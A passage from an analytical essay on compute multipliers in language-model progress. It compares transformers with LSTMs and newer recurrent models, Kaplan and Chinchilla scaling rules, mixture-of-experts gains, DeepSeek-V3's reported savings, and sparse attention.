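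Sanderson and colleagues estimated a multiplier of 20 to 50 from the translation results in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. For the lower figure, they divided 7.7×10¹⁹ FLOP, which they attribute to the best earlier English–French model, by the 3.3×10¹⁸ FLOP used to train the smaller transformer. For the upper figure, they divided the 1.2×10²¹ FLOP of a convolutional ensemble, a group of networks that make predictions jointly, by the 2.3×10¹⁹ FLOP of the larger transformer. Neither comparison is with an LSTM. The 2017 paper lists 7.7×10¹⁹ FLOP for another convolutional ensemble, which translated English to German, not French. An ensemble sets a high baseline because its training compute includes that of every network in it.

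At those two transformer budgets, the MIT fits give multipliers of about 90 and 175, three to four times higher than Sanderson and colleagues' figures. This isn't much of a contradiction, given how different the reference models are. The translation results support a large lead at around 10¹⁹ FLOP, but they can't show whether it grows.

### Reasons to doubt the LSTM's exponent

Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little literature on scaling LSTMs. They tuned only the learning rate separately at each size. They acknowledge that extensive tuning at every size might improve the LSTM's scaling, but that this would be infeasible for much larger models. The gap between SGD and Adam on transformers also looked fundamental until better settings narrowed it.

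One training setting may have handicapped the LSTM. The MIT runs followed the older recipe, in which the signal used to update the network's parameters travels back through at most 32 tokens, so the LSTM had little chance to learn that a word 100 tokens earlier matters. A transformer trained on the same 128-token passage can learn from all of it.

A less obvious problem is that making these LSTMs bigger mostly meant enlarging their token table. This table has one row for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary and one column for each unit of width. At a width of 384, it accounted for 19.3 million of the largest LSTM's 20.5 million parameters, leaving only about 1.2 million for the recurrent layer, the part that makes it an LSTM. In the largest transformer, the layers held more than half of the 29 million parameters.

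The table is only about 3% of the hypothetical 390-billion-parameter LSTM, so there is no particular reason to expect a slope fitted to models that are nearly all table to hold for it. The true slope could be steeper or shallower. Kaplan and colleagues left such tables out of their parameter counts because the scaling laws came out much cleaner without them. The smallest MIT transformers are also almost entirely table, but layers make up most of the larger ones, and other researchers have measured transformer exponents at larger scales.

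Other studies mostly suggest that the exponents hardly depend on the architecture. Gundlach and colleagues cite Hestness and colleagues (2017) and Bansal and colleagues (2022) for this. Theoretical work often traces the exponent to the data. Merrill and colleagues also write that architecture choices generally change the exponents little. However, Tay and colleagues (2023) scaled up ten architectures and found that the best one could change with scale.

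The studies from 2017 and 2022 are weaker evidence against a growing lead than they seem, because they measured how loss falls with the amount of training data. Two architectures can share a data exponent and still differ in how well they use extra parameters. If β, the data exponent, is 0.22 for both, and α, the exponent for model size, is 0.25 for one and 0.18 for the other, the formula a = αβ/(α + β) gives compute exponents of 0.117 and 0.099. That difference is nearly as large as the one between the retro transformer and the LSTM. Still, most comparisons have found only small differences between exponents, so a large difference in one experiment is worth checking, particularly when the architecture with the unusual exponent is the less studied one.

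### Recurrent models after the LSTM

If a fixed-size memory causes the weak exponent, newer recurrent models should have a weak exponent too. Most of them make the state update linear, so processors can combine the steps of a sequence in parallel, and many store their memory as a matrix of numbers instead of the LSTM's short list. Research groups have trained them at far larger scales than the MIT experiment.

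Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these comparisons in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*. They trained 292 transformers and 380 xLSTM models, a successor to the LSTM, with 80 million to 7 billion parameters and up to 8.5×10²² FLOP. The xLSTM needed less compute than the transformer to reach the same loss throughout this range. Several members of the group, including LSTM co-inventor Sepp Hochreiter, work at NXAI, a company that develops xLSTM, so an independent replication would be useful.

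The exponents are almost the same, at 0.047 to 0.050 for the transformer and 0.046 to 0.047 for the xLSTM, depending on the number of training tokens per parameter. (Beck and colleagues fitted the whole loss, without subtracting an irreducible part, so these exponents are comparable with each other but not with the MIT ones.) Taken literally, the exponents mean the xLSTM's lead shrinks by 5% to 13% with each tenfold increase in compute. They are published to only three decimal places, so rounding alone could produce most of that shrinkage. In the MIT fits, the retro transformer's lead over the old LSTM more than doubles with each tenfold increase in compute.

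The xLSTM's lead seems to come from the amount of compute attention uses on long passages. Beck and colleagues trained on passages of 8,192 tokens, 64 times longer than in the MIT runs. When each architecture had its best division of compute, xLSTMs and transformers with the same number of parameters reached about the same loss. The xLSTM came out ahead because it used less compute to process long passages, which left more for a larger model, and its advantage grew with passage length. Its lead is therefore weak evidence about which architecture learns more from a given amount of text.

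Merrill and colleagues compared a transformer with a purely recurrent model built on Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent layer whose state is a matrix, and with a hybrid that has one attention layer for every three Gated DeltaNet layers. They trained each at seven sizes, from 60 million to about a billion parameters, and recorded the loss at five amounts of data. They found no statistically distinguishable differences in α or β between the three. Combining the best estimates of α and β gives compute exponents of 0.115 for the transformer, 0.111 for the hybrid and 0.101 for the purely recurrent model.

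The transformer has the highest estimated exponent, as in the MIT experiment, and if the difference from the purely recurrent model were real, the transformer's lead would grow by a factor of about 1.4 per tenfold increase in compute. But in projections from the same fits, the purely recurrent model needs more training tokens than the transformer to reach a fixed loss at 1 billion parameters, and 1.7 times fewer at 70 billion. The two results can conflict because Merrill and colleagues let each architecture have its own irreducible loss, and a slightly lower irreducible loss can outweigh a slightly lower exponent. When the exponents are this close, the data do not determine which model gains more from scale.

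Their best-supported result is a difference in the constants. When they fixed the exponents at the same value for every architecture, the hybrid's data term was 83.7 and the transformer's was 94.9, and the confidence intervals did not overlap. Because this fit assumes the exponents are equal, it can't be evidence that they are. At 10²² FLOP they project a loss of 2.27 for the hybrid and 2.31 for the transformer, but the margin of error is wide enough that there may be no difference.

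They also trained a hybrid of 7 billion parameters on about 6 trillion tokens, which is about 2.5×10²³ FLOP by the standard approximation. It matched the loss of a closely comparable transformer after 35% fewer tokens, and the transformer's score on MMLU, a knowledge test, after 49% fewer. This is only one pair of models, with a few differences in settings, but at a scale that matters in practice. The hybrid did better with three-quarters of its layers recurrent.

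*Every Attention Matters* (2025) describes a similar pattern with linear attention, which needs less compute than ordinary attention and also uses a fixed-size memory. In its fitted curves of loss against compute, mixtures of linear and ordinary attention consistently do better than ordinary attention alone, and a mixture with seven linear layers for each ordinary one performs well at large budgets. Linear attention alone matched ordinary attention on most tasks but was worse at retrieving information from the passage. So a fixed-size memory hurts recall, but adding a few ordinary attention layers appears to be enough to fix this.

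These results make it unlikely that recurrence itself caused the gap in the MIT experiment. Besides their new memory, the newer models have many layers, and between the memory layers they use the transformer's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. The MIT LSTM had one layer and none of these additions. Some of the difference between 0.067 and 0.089 may come from depth and feed-forward layers rather than attention. Nobody has separated these effects by adding the transformer's other features to an LSTM one at a time and refitting the exponent.

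This matters less for measuring historical progress. Before 2017, developers used LSTMs roughly like MIT's, so the compute saved by replacing them is the right thing to measure, whatever caused the saving. But the multiplier of 1,400 measures the gain over one old recipe, and a later, better-tuned recurrent model can eliminate most of that gain. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how much attention would help a developer who could use a modern recurrent network.

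The most direct evidence about LSTMs at scale comes from *ParaRNN* (Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues at Apple, 2025), which presents a way to train non-linear recurrent networks in parallel. The method writes the whole sequence of updates as one system of equations, starts from a guess at every state, and improves all the guesses at once with Newton's method, which repeatedly solves a linear approximation of the system. Three rounds were enough in the paper's runs, and training was up to 665 times faster than step-by-step processing. The method requires extra arithmetic, which the paper limits by simplifying the LSTM's equations.

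Danieli and colleagues' adapted LSTM, with 7 billion parameters, reached a perplexity comparable to that of similarly sized transformers. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. Training a model of that size on 20 tokens per parameter takes about 6×10²¹ FLOP. With that much compute, the MIT fits instead predict a wide gap, with a perplexity of about 27 for the LSTM and 15 for the modern transformer. This is not a clean test of the exponent, because the adapted LSTM differs from the 2017 recipe and models of similar size need not have used similar compute. But a thousandfold disadvantage should be hard to miss, and Danieli and colleagues did not find one.

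## How much does compute-optimal data scaling save at each level of compute?

A developer can also reach a lower loss with a given amount of compute by dividing it better between a larger model and more training text. Kaplan and colleagues published a rule for this division in 2020. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that the large models of the day were far too big for the amount of text they were trained on. Compared with following the 2020 rule exactly, the corrected division saves almost no compute between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOP, but it saves a factor of about 3.4 at 10²² and about 18 at 10²⁴. The best-known developers did not follow the 2020 rule exactly, and the saving for their models was probably a factor of three to six.

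### Two rules for splitting a budget

Training compute is C = 6ND for a model with N parameters trained on D tokens, so doubling the model's size at fixed compute halves the number of training tokens. A larger model can capture more of the patterns in language, but it has fewer examples to learn them from.

Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models learn more from each token, so they advised training very large models and stopping long before the loss levels off. They estimated that the best model size N grows with compute C as C^0.73, and the best amount of training text D as C^0.27. With ten times more compute, the best model is therefore 5.4 times larger but trains on only 1.9 times more text. At roughly 10²⁴ FLOP, their rule for compute predicted a lower loss than their rule for data allowed with so little text, so they concluded that the rules must break down at or before that point.

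Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best split in three ways: from the lowest loss that any run reached at each level of compute, from nine fixed budgets across which they varied the model size, and from a formula fitted to all the runs. The exponent for N came out at 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. Model size and data should therefore grow about equally, which became the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter. The fitted formula is

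L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Minimising it with 6ND = C gives N ≈ 0.60·C^0.45 and D ≈ 0.28·C^0.55.

To test the rule, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This used the same amount of compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on the knowledge test MMLU, against 60.0% for Gopher, and predicted text better on every part of a large public collection. The comparison is imperfect because Chinchilla also used a different optimiser and a slightly different tokeniser, and these were the only two comparable runs at that scale.

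### Why the 2020 rule was wrong

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced Kaplan's result and then corrected one choice at a time. They used over 900 training runs, models of 5 to 901 million parameters, and two collections of web text. The exponent for model size fell with each correction:

| Setup | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
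|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's choices | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Counting the compute of the output layer | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Shortening the warmup | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Matching learning-rate decay to each run's length | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Tuning the optimiser for each model size, without decay | 0.518 | 0.497 |

When Kaplan and colleagues left the token table out of their parameter counts, they also left out the compute of the output layer, which calculates a probability for every token in the vocabulary. This understated compute by about 10% for their largest models and about 90% for their smallest.

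Kaplan and colleagues gave every model a warmup, the opening phase in which the learning rate rises to its full value, of about 1.6 billion tokens. The best amount of text for small models was close to that or less, so those models needed extra tokens to get through the warmup. The batch of about half a million tokens per training step was also too large for small models, which got only a few hundred steps. Kaplan and colleagues noticed the batch problem and corrected for it, which lowered their exponent from 0.88 to 0.73. Porian and colleagues got 0.717 when they fixed the batch size and left the other two errors in place.

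These errors are worst in the smallest models and make the best small model look smaller than it is, so a line through the results is too steep. Pearce and Song (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*. They took Chinchilla's formula as true, simulated models in Kaplan's size range, and left out the embedding parameters (the token table). The simulated exponent was close to 0.73.

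*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found that the choice of which parameters to count barely changes Chinchilla's own results. This is compatible with Pearce and Song, probably because Chinchilla's smallest models had 70 million parameters, while Kaplan's had under a thousand outside the token embeddings.

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the gap to Kaplan's learning-rate decay, the gradual lowering of the learning rate during training. Porian and colleagues found that the decay explains little of the gap, and their final setup reproduces Chinchilla's exponent without any decay.

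### From two rules to a multiplier

Gundlach and colleagues take Chinchilla's formula as the truth and ask how much compute a developer wastes by splitting the budget Kaplan's way. They convert Kaplan's rule to

N = 3.6×10⁻⁶·C^0.73 and D = 4.6×10⁴·C^0.27

Putting these into the formula gives the reducible loss of a run that follows Kaplan's rule:

R(C) = 28,738/C^0.248 + 20.3/C^0.0756

The first term comes from the size of the model, the second from the amount of data. With the best split, reaching a reducible loss R takes 5.4×10¹⁹/R^6.51 FLOP. The multiplier is the compute that the Kaplan run used divided by this amount:

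f(C) = C·R(C)^6.51/(5.4×10¹⁹)

For example, at 10²² FLOP, Kaplan's rule prescribes 41 billion parameters and 40 billion tokens, for which the formula predicts a loss of 2.23. The best split uses a much smaller model and reaches the same loss with 2.9×10²¹ FLOP, so the multiplier is 3.4.

Gundlach and colleagues call this function M(C), where C is the compute of the run using the old method, Kaplan scaling. The last column below instead gives the multiplier at the new method's compute.

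| Compute (FLOP) | Parameters, Kaplan's rule | Parameters, best split | Multiplier if this is the Kaplan run's compute | Multiplier if this is the Chinchilla run's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 1.7 million | 10 million | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| 10¹⁸ | 50 million | 81 million | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.4 billion | 0.64 billion | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 10²² | 41 billion | 5.2 billion | 3.4 | 6.1 |
| 10²⁴ | 1.2 trillion | 41 billion | 18 | 160 |

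The two conventions differ ninefold in the last row because a Chinchilla run of 10²⁴ FLOP matches a Kaplan run of 1.6×10²⁶ FLOP, and Kaplan's rule is much further from the best split at that larger budget than at 10²⁴. The factor of 3.7 that Gundlach and colleagues add to their historical total is the saving at 1.3×10²² FLOP under the first convention.

### Why the gain shrinks and then grows

On a graph of model size against compute, the two rules are straight lines with different slopes, so they cross once, at about 6×10¹⁸ FLOP, where both recommend a model of about 180 million parameters. Kaplan's rule makes the model too small below the crossing and too large above it. The multiplier is 1 at the crossing and rises on both sides. Unlike the multiplier for the toy method with the steeper loss curve, it can't fall below 1, because the comparison is with the best split at every budget.

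The loss also changes little near the best split. By Chinchilla's formula, a model twice the best size needs about 16% more compute to reach the same loss, and one eight times the best size needs 3.4 times as much. The multiplier therefore stays close to 1 for two or three orders of magnitude around the crossing and then rises quickly. Kaplan's experiments went up to 1.5 billion parameters, and their rule wastes little compute in much of that range.

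At very large budgets, a Kaplan run has too little training text, so the data term dominates its loss. Its reducible loss then falls as C^(−0.076), compared with C^(−0.154) for the best split. In this limit the Kaplan rule roughly halves the exponent, and the multiplier grows about tenfold for every hundredfold increase in the Kaplan run's compute. Gundlach and colleagues present the correction as a scale-dependent gain that does not change the exponent, which is true at moderate budgets but not in this limit.

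They also give a simpler power law for budgets above about 10²³ FLOP, which keeps only the data term. It gives 3.0 at 10²³ and 9.5 at 10²⁴, while their full formula gives 7.3 and 18, so the full formula is preferable.

### How far to trust the table

The first row, at 10¹⁶ FLOP, has little support. The smallest run in Hoffmann and colleagues' grid took about 2×10¹⁸ FLOP, so this row is far outside the fitted range. Kaplan's parameter count also leaves out the token embedding table, which would be larger than the other 1.7 million parameters combined.

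Kaplan's rule can also be read in two ways that differ by a factor of two in compute. Its C is an idealised compute for training with very small batches, and a run at the batch size that Kaplan and colleagues recommend does twice as much arithmetic. Gundlach and colleagues put the whole budget into the rule, which at 10²¹ FLOP gives 7.7 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues report 4.68 billion, which is what the rule gives for half the budget. On Hoffmann and colleagues' reading, the multiplier is lowest near 10²⁰ FLOP and is only 2.1 at 10²² and 8.7 at 10²⁴.

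Hoffmann and colleagues tested the two rules directly at 10²¹ FLOP, with models of 4.74 and 2.80 billion parameters. The smaller model did better. By their formula, the difference is equivalent to only about 24% of the compute, so the experiment supports the direction of the correction but gives little evidence of its size at 10²⁴ FLOP.

The constants are uncertain too. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) partly reconstructed the original data and disputed the fitted values and their confidence intervals. The formula's exponent for compute, 0.154, is also larger than the 0.093 for the transformers Gundlach and colleagues trained. If N and D both had an exponent of 0.186 in the formula, which would give 0.093 for compute, a model eight times too large would waste a factor of 2.2 in compute instead of 3.4.

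Far extrapolation makes this worse. In the tests in *Skaling* (2026), the Chinchilla formula's errors were mostly three to seven times as large far outside the fitted range as within it. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports that a formula fitted only to runs with one ratio of tokens to parameters predicts other ratios poorly, and that Kaplan's form does worse than Chinchilla's. Hoffmann and colleagues varied the ratio in their runs, but at 10²⁴ FLOP Kaplan's rule gives one token for every nine parameters, which is fewer tokens per parameter than in any of the large models they list. The 18 in the table is therefore a rough figure, and the 160 is even rougher.

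### Did developers follow Kaplan's rule?

Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders don't know which scaling rule the developers of many models used. But the sizes of several large models are public, so we can use Chinchilla's formula to calculate how much compute their split between parameters and data wasted. The ranges below cover the two readings of Kaplan's rule, and each multiplier is for the amount of compute used in that run.

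| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Parameters under Kaplan's rule | Multiplier under Kaplan's rule | Multiplier for the actual split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 168 billion | 170–280 billion | 4.4–8.2 | 3.4 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 310–510 billion | 5.8–11 | 3.0 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 440–720 billion | 6.8–13 | 3.9 |
| MT-NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 640 billion–1.1 trillion | 8.2–17 | 6.3 |

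Developers made all four models smaller than Kaplan's rule prescribes and trained them on more text. The correction was worth a factor of three to six for these models, at most about half of what the rule implies. Kaplan and colleagues had observed in 2020 that hardware constraints usually lead researchers to train smaller models for longer than is optimal. But the rule still influenced developers. From GPT-3 to MT-NLG, parameters tripled while tokens stayed near 300 billion, so almost all the added compute went into size.

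By the formula, the optimal model for Gopher's compute budget has about 40 billion parameters. Chinchilla has 70 billion, and by the same calculation its split between parameters and training data wasted about 20% of its compute.

### A gain that ends when the mistake does

Forethought reads the MIT result as a gain of about nothing at 10²⁰ FLOP and tenfold or more at frontier scale. The full formula gives larger gains, 46-fold for a Kaplan run of 10²⁵ FLOP and 130-fold for one of 10²⁶. But these figures compare good practice with continued use of the 2020 rule long after it had stopped working. A developer who switched in 2022 got a one-time improvement of perhaps three to six times, and the multiplier relative to that developer's current practice is 1 at every scale.

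With Kaplan's rule as the reference algorithm, and with compute growing at its historical rate, the correction would appear as about 70% algorithmic progress a year between 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP, just as the toy method appeared as 33%. Developers do keep a steeper loss curve, so each further increase in compute lowers loss more than it would have under the old rule, but they get that benefit only by adding compute.

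The 2022 estimates may still contain some error. Hoffmann and colleagues saw the best model size grow more slowly at high budgets than a power law predicts, and warned that they might still be overestimating it. Their methods also disagree at large scale. For a model of a trillion parameters, the first calls for 1.3×10²⁶ FLOP and 21 trillion tokens, and the third for 5.7×10²⁶ FLOP and 94 trillion tokens. But if the formula is right, following the first method at 1.3×10²⁶ FLOP wastes only about 35% of the compute. Avoiding that waste would be worthwhile, but the saving would be far smaller than that from the 2022 correction.

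The correction could also be found with little compute. Porian and colleagues recovered Chinchilla's rule with a tuning sweep of 2.0×10²⁰ FLOP and a scaling experiment of 1.5×10²⁰, which together took less than a thousandth of the compute DeepMind used to train Gopher. They knew which answer to look for, which must have helped a great deal. Gundlach and colleagues argue that scale-dependent gains are hard to find in small experiments, and Kaplan's error is a good example of how such experiments mislead, but a gain that appears only at 10²³ FLOP doesn't necessarily take that much compute to find.

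### Departures from the optimum since Chinchilla

Training on twenty tokens per parameter minimises the training loss for a fixed training budget, but developers also care about the compute needed to run a model, which is proportional to its size. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes models far above this ratio as deliberately overtrained, so that they are small and cheap to run. By Chinchilla's formula, a model half the best size for its training budget uses about 16% more training compute than the loss it reaches requires, and a model a quarter of the best size uses 1.8 times as much as required. This can be worthwhile for a model with many users.

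Overtraining of this kind doesn't change the lesson, because a developer who always trains a model of half the best size wastes the same 16% at every compute budget. Overtraining does make recent models look slightly less efficient than they could be when progress is measured by training compute alone.

Knowing the right scaling rule doesn't remove the penalty from a shortage of text. Hoffmann and colleagues assumed that developers use each token about once, though even Chinchilla was trained on Wikipedia more than three times over. By their formula, 15 trillion distinct tokens are the right amount for about 10²⁵ FLOP. If a developer has only that much text and repeating it doesn't help, all compute beyond that must go into a larger model, as nearly all of it did under Kaplan's rule. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would then use about 1.5 times the compute needed to get the same result with enough text,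 and a run of 10²⁷ about 5 times. Repetition probably does help somewhat, so these figures are upper estimates. But the penalty grows with compute, as the penalty from Kaplan's rule did, so a method for learning more from the same text would save most in the largest runs.

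## Do mixture of experts, data filtering and reinforcement learning also pay more at scale?

Gundlach and colleagues identified two gains that grow with compute, the transformer and Chinchilla scaling. They counted mixture of experts as a constant gain of at most twofold, and left data filtering and reinforcement learning out of their total for 2023. In newer measurements, the gain from mixture of experts is closer to sevenfold in large runs and seems to grow slowly with compute. The gain from data filtering shrinks as compute grows. Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks probably needs a capable model to start from, but its compute multiplier is unknown.

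### How mixture of experts saves compute

In a standard, or dense, transformer, every token uses every parameter. Most of the arithmetic happens in the feed-forward networks, which process each token separately. A mixture-of-experts model replaces each of these networks with many networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few experts for each token. The model can then have far more parameters with about the same arithmetic per token. Training compute is about six times the number of active parameters, meaning those that a token uses, multiplied by the number of tokens.

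For example, Ling-mini-beta, a test model from the Chinese company Ant Group, has 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.855 billion are active. Its router picks 12 of 384 experts for each token, and one further expert processes every token.

The router adds computation because it scores every expert for every token. According to *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues, 2024), this computation grows in proportion to the width of the network, while the rest of the computation in a layer grows with the square of the width. Wider models can therefore use more and smaller experts. Krajewski and colleagues define granularity, G, as the number of pieces into which they split an expert of the usual size. In their fits, the best G is 8 for a run of 3×10¹⁸ FLOP and 64 for one of 6×10²⁴. Because routing takes up a smaller share of the computation in larger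 models, there is some reason to expect the gain to grow with compute.

### Estimates from 2 to over 40

Gundlach and colleagues did not test mixture of experts, because routing makes it hard to implement and measure in small models. They took their figure of a twofold gain from other people's comparisons. A 2021 study of image models found slightly less than that, and a 2024 comparison at matched compute found substantially less. Another 2024 study reported larger gains but did not control for compute. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that newer ways of increasing the number of experts might give a gain that depends on scale.

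Krajewski and colleagues, mostly at the University of Warsaw, trained over 100 models with 129 million to 3.7 billion parameters on 16 to 130 billion tokens. Their mixture-of-experts layers always had 64 times as many parameters as the feed-forward network they replaced. With N for the total number of parameters and D for the training tokens, they fitted

L = 0.47 + (18.1 + 2.1/G^0.58)/N^0.115 + 30.8/D^0.147

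for mixture of experts and

L = 0.47 + 16.3/N^0.126 + 26.7/D^0.127

for dense transformers. They conclude that a mixture-of-experts run of 10²⁰ FLOP matches a dense run with 20 times as much compute, and that the multiplier passes 40 beyond 10²⁵ FLOP. That is a rise of about 15% for each tenfold increase in compute. The exponents supply only part of it. At a fixed granularity, the two formulas give compute exponents of 0.0645 and 0.0632, which raises the multiplier by 5% per tenfold increase. The rest comes mainly from the finer experts that larger models can afford.

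At Ant Group, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained over 300 models and fitted the multiplier directly instead of the loss. In their law, it depends on compute C, on granularity, and on the activation ratio A, the share of experts that each token uses. With a base-10 logarithm for C and a base-2 logarithm for G, which reproduce their published results, the law is

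M = (1/(A + 0.0163))^k, with k = 0.0761·log C − 1.23 + 0.117·log G − 0.0167·(log G)²

For a model with an activation ratio of 3.1% and a granularity of 12, k is 0.65 at 10²² FLOP and the multiplier is about 7.2. Each tenfold increase in compute raises k by 0.0761, which raises the multiplier by about 26%. At the historical growth rate of training compute, this increase would appear as about 15% algorithmic progress a year.

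| Source | Activation ratio | Largest runs in the fit (FLOP) | Multiplier at 10²⁰ | Multiplier at 10²² | Multiplier at 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues (review) | varies | no fit | at most 2 | at most 2 | at most 2 |
| Tian and colleagues | 3.1% | 3×10²⁰ | 4.6 | 7.2 | 14 |
| Krajewski and colleagues | 1.6% | about 7×10¹⁹ | 20 | between 20 and 40 | over 40 |

The 7×10¹⁹ figure is based on the assumption that the largest model's 3.7 billion parameters include all its experts, which would leave about 86 million active. Tian and colleagues also count only the forward pass, in which the model calculates a prediction. This is about a third of the usual total. Converting to the usual count would lower their multipliers by about a tenth, far too little to close the gap.

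### Why the estimates differ

Tian and colleagues give three reasons why their multiplier is lower than the Warsaw group's: a different definition of granularity, a less sparse model, and training settings that they tuned at each scale. The first two can be checked with their own law. Their definition makes each expert half as large for the same G, so the Warsaw group's G = 16 corresponds to their G = 8. With G = 8 and an activation ratio of one in 64, the law's multiplier at 10²⁰ FLOP rises only from 4.6 to 5.5, so almost all of the gap to the Warsaw group's 20 must come from something else.

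The training settings are the most likely source of the difference. Krajewski and colleagues used uniform settings across their experiments, while Tian and colleagues found that the best settings change with compute and differ between dense and mixture-of-experts models. Mixture-of-experts models work better with larger batches. A poorly tuned dense baseline would inflate the gain. Because the exponent is only 0.063, a dense reducible loss 8% too high would be enough to raise the gain from 5.5 to 20.

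The Warsaw figure for 10²⁵ FLOP is even less reliable, because the largest runs behind it were five orders of magnitude smaller. Its fitted irreducible loss of 0.47 is also far below the 1.68 to 2.01 that other researchers found for web text. At 5×10²⁵ FLOP, the formula predicts a loss of 1.37, which is below the minimum in any of those fits. The Warsaw runs may have used different text, but a fit with the wrong irreducible loss can match small runs well and still be badly wrong when extrapolated this far.

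Tian and colleagues also tested their law well outside the fitted range by training Ling-mini-beta and a dense model of 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. By the standard approximation, Ling-mini-beta took 5×10²¹ FLOP and the dense model 3.7×10²², a ratio of 7.1. Their final losses were within about 0.01 of each other, and Ling-mini-beta averaged 45.5 on a set of benchmarks against 44.0 for the dense model. By Chinchilla's formula, a loss difference of 0.01 at this scale corresponds to about 18% of the compute, so the true multiplier is probably between 6 and 8.5. If the multiplier had stopped growing at 3×10²⁰ FLOP, the law would have given about 5. The result is therefore evidence that the multiplier keeps growing beyond that point, though one pair of models is not enough to determine how fast.

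Other comparisons show similar gains. DeepSeekMoE, with 2.8 billion active parameters out of 16 billion, matched a dense model of 7 billion, a gain of about 2.5 times. Sanderson and colleagues cite a gain of about 7 times for Google's Switch Transformer over a dense model with the same arithmetic per token. These models differ in design, and a scaling law fitted to one design can't safely be applied to another. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) compares five earlier scaling laws, none of which includes all four of total parameters, active parameters, data and granularity.

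A constant factor of 2 is therefore probably too low for recent large models. But the gain from mixture of experts grows much more slowly with scale than the transformer's gain over the LSTM, which more than doubles with each tenfold increase in compute in the MIT fits. Tian and colleagues' law gives a multiplier of 2.9 even at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so most of the gain from mixture of experts is already present in runs that a university could afford.

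### A study that found the opposite

In 2022, Clark and colleagues concluded that mixture of experts helps only up to a certain model size, beyond which dense models do better. They had trained every model on 130 billion tokens, and both later groups think this caused the result. With the token count fixed, larger models are undertrained, and a mixture-of-experts model needs more tokens than a dense one to do its best. At 10²² FLOP, Tian and colleagues' fits put the optimum at about 320 billion tokens for mixture of experts and 180 billion for a dense model. Ling-mini-beta also started more slowly than its dense counterpart and caught up later.

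This explanation is plausible, but the Warsaw formula doesn't produce the reversal. With the published constants, the mixture-of-experts model stays ahead at 130 billion tokens however large the models grow, because its data term is lower by about 0.3. Either the formula fails for badly undertrained models or something else in the 2022 experiments contributed, such as the use of experts larger than the best size. As this dispute illustrates, a scaling experiment can get the direction of a trend wrong by holding the wrong thing constant. Kaplan's fixed warmup had a similar effect.

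### DeepSeek-V3's apparent elevenfold saving

DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, is often cited as evidence that better algorithms can save a lot of compute at full scale. Its final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. Meta's Llama 3.1, a dense model with 405 billion parameters, took 30.84 million chip-hours on H100s, which are better chips, and performed about as well or worse. Sanderson and colleagues use the ratio between the two, 11, as the upper end of their estimate for mixture of experts, but they also list reasons to distrust it.

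Chip hours measure time rather than arithmetic, so they depend on the chip, how much of its speed a developer manages to use, and the precision of the numbers. DeepSeek used mixed-precision training, which stores some numbers with fewer digits. Like FlashAttention, this saves time by making operations faster without reducing their number, so it leaves the compute multiplier unchanged.

DeepSeek also changed the attention mechanism, and the two companies used different training data. No one compared the models by pretraining loss. The Llama figures that Sanderson and colleagues use are for the Instruct version, which was trained further after pretraining to follow instructions, so some of the difference in benchmark scores may come from that stage. Some observers also doubt the reported hours, which cover only the final run and not the experiments before it.

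The ratio of 11 is therefore a rough estimate of how much compute one company's whole recipe saved over another's. It is consistent with a multiplier of 7 or more for mixture of experts, but equally with a smaller multiplier combined with several other improvements. It also comes from a single scale, so it can't show whether the gain grows with compute. If DeepSeek had trained both recipes with a thousandth of the compute and found a ratio of 3, that would be good evidence that it does.

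Josephson uses DeepSeek-V3 to argue both that algorithms can advance even with limited hardware and that the innovations behind the model work best at scale. These claims are compatible because DeepSeek had worse chips than Meta, but its training run was still far larger than those in the small-model experiments.

### Attention variants save on length and memory

Sanderson and colleagues classify sparse attention and multi-query attention as compute-dependent, along with mixture of experts. But the savings from the two attention methods depend mostly on passage length and memory, which a developer can change without changing training compute.

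Sparse attention lets each token in a passage of n tokens draw on only about √n others, chosen so that information can still spread through the whole passage in several steps. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, attention comparisons take n/(12d) times as much arithmetic as the rest of a network of width d. Removing them entirely without losing quality would therefore cut total arithmetic by a factor of at most 1 + n/(12d).

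| Passage length (tokens) | Largest possible saving, width 4,096 | Largest possible saving, width 16,384 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| 32,768 | 1.67 | 1.17 |
| 131,072 | 3.7 | 1.67 |

At a given passage length, the possible saving from sparse attention shrinks as the model gets wider, which is the opposite of what "compute-dependent" suggests. Larger developers have gained more from sparse attention largely because they train on longer passages. Sanderson and colleagues themselves cite a 2025 study that found that making attention denser improved performance more efficiently than making the model larger and its attention sparser, for passages of around 32,000 tokens.

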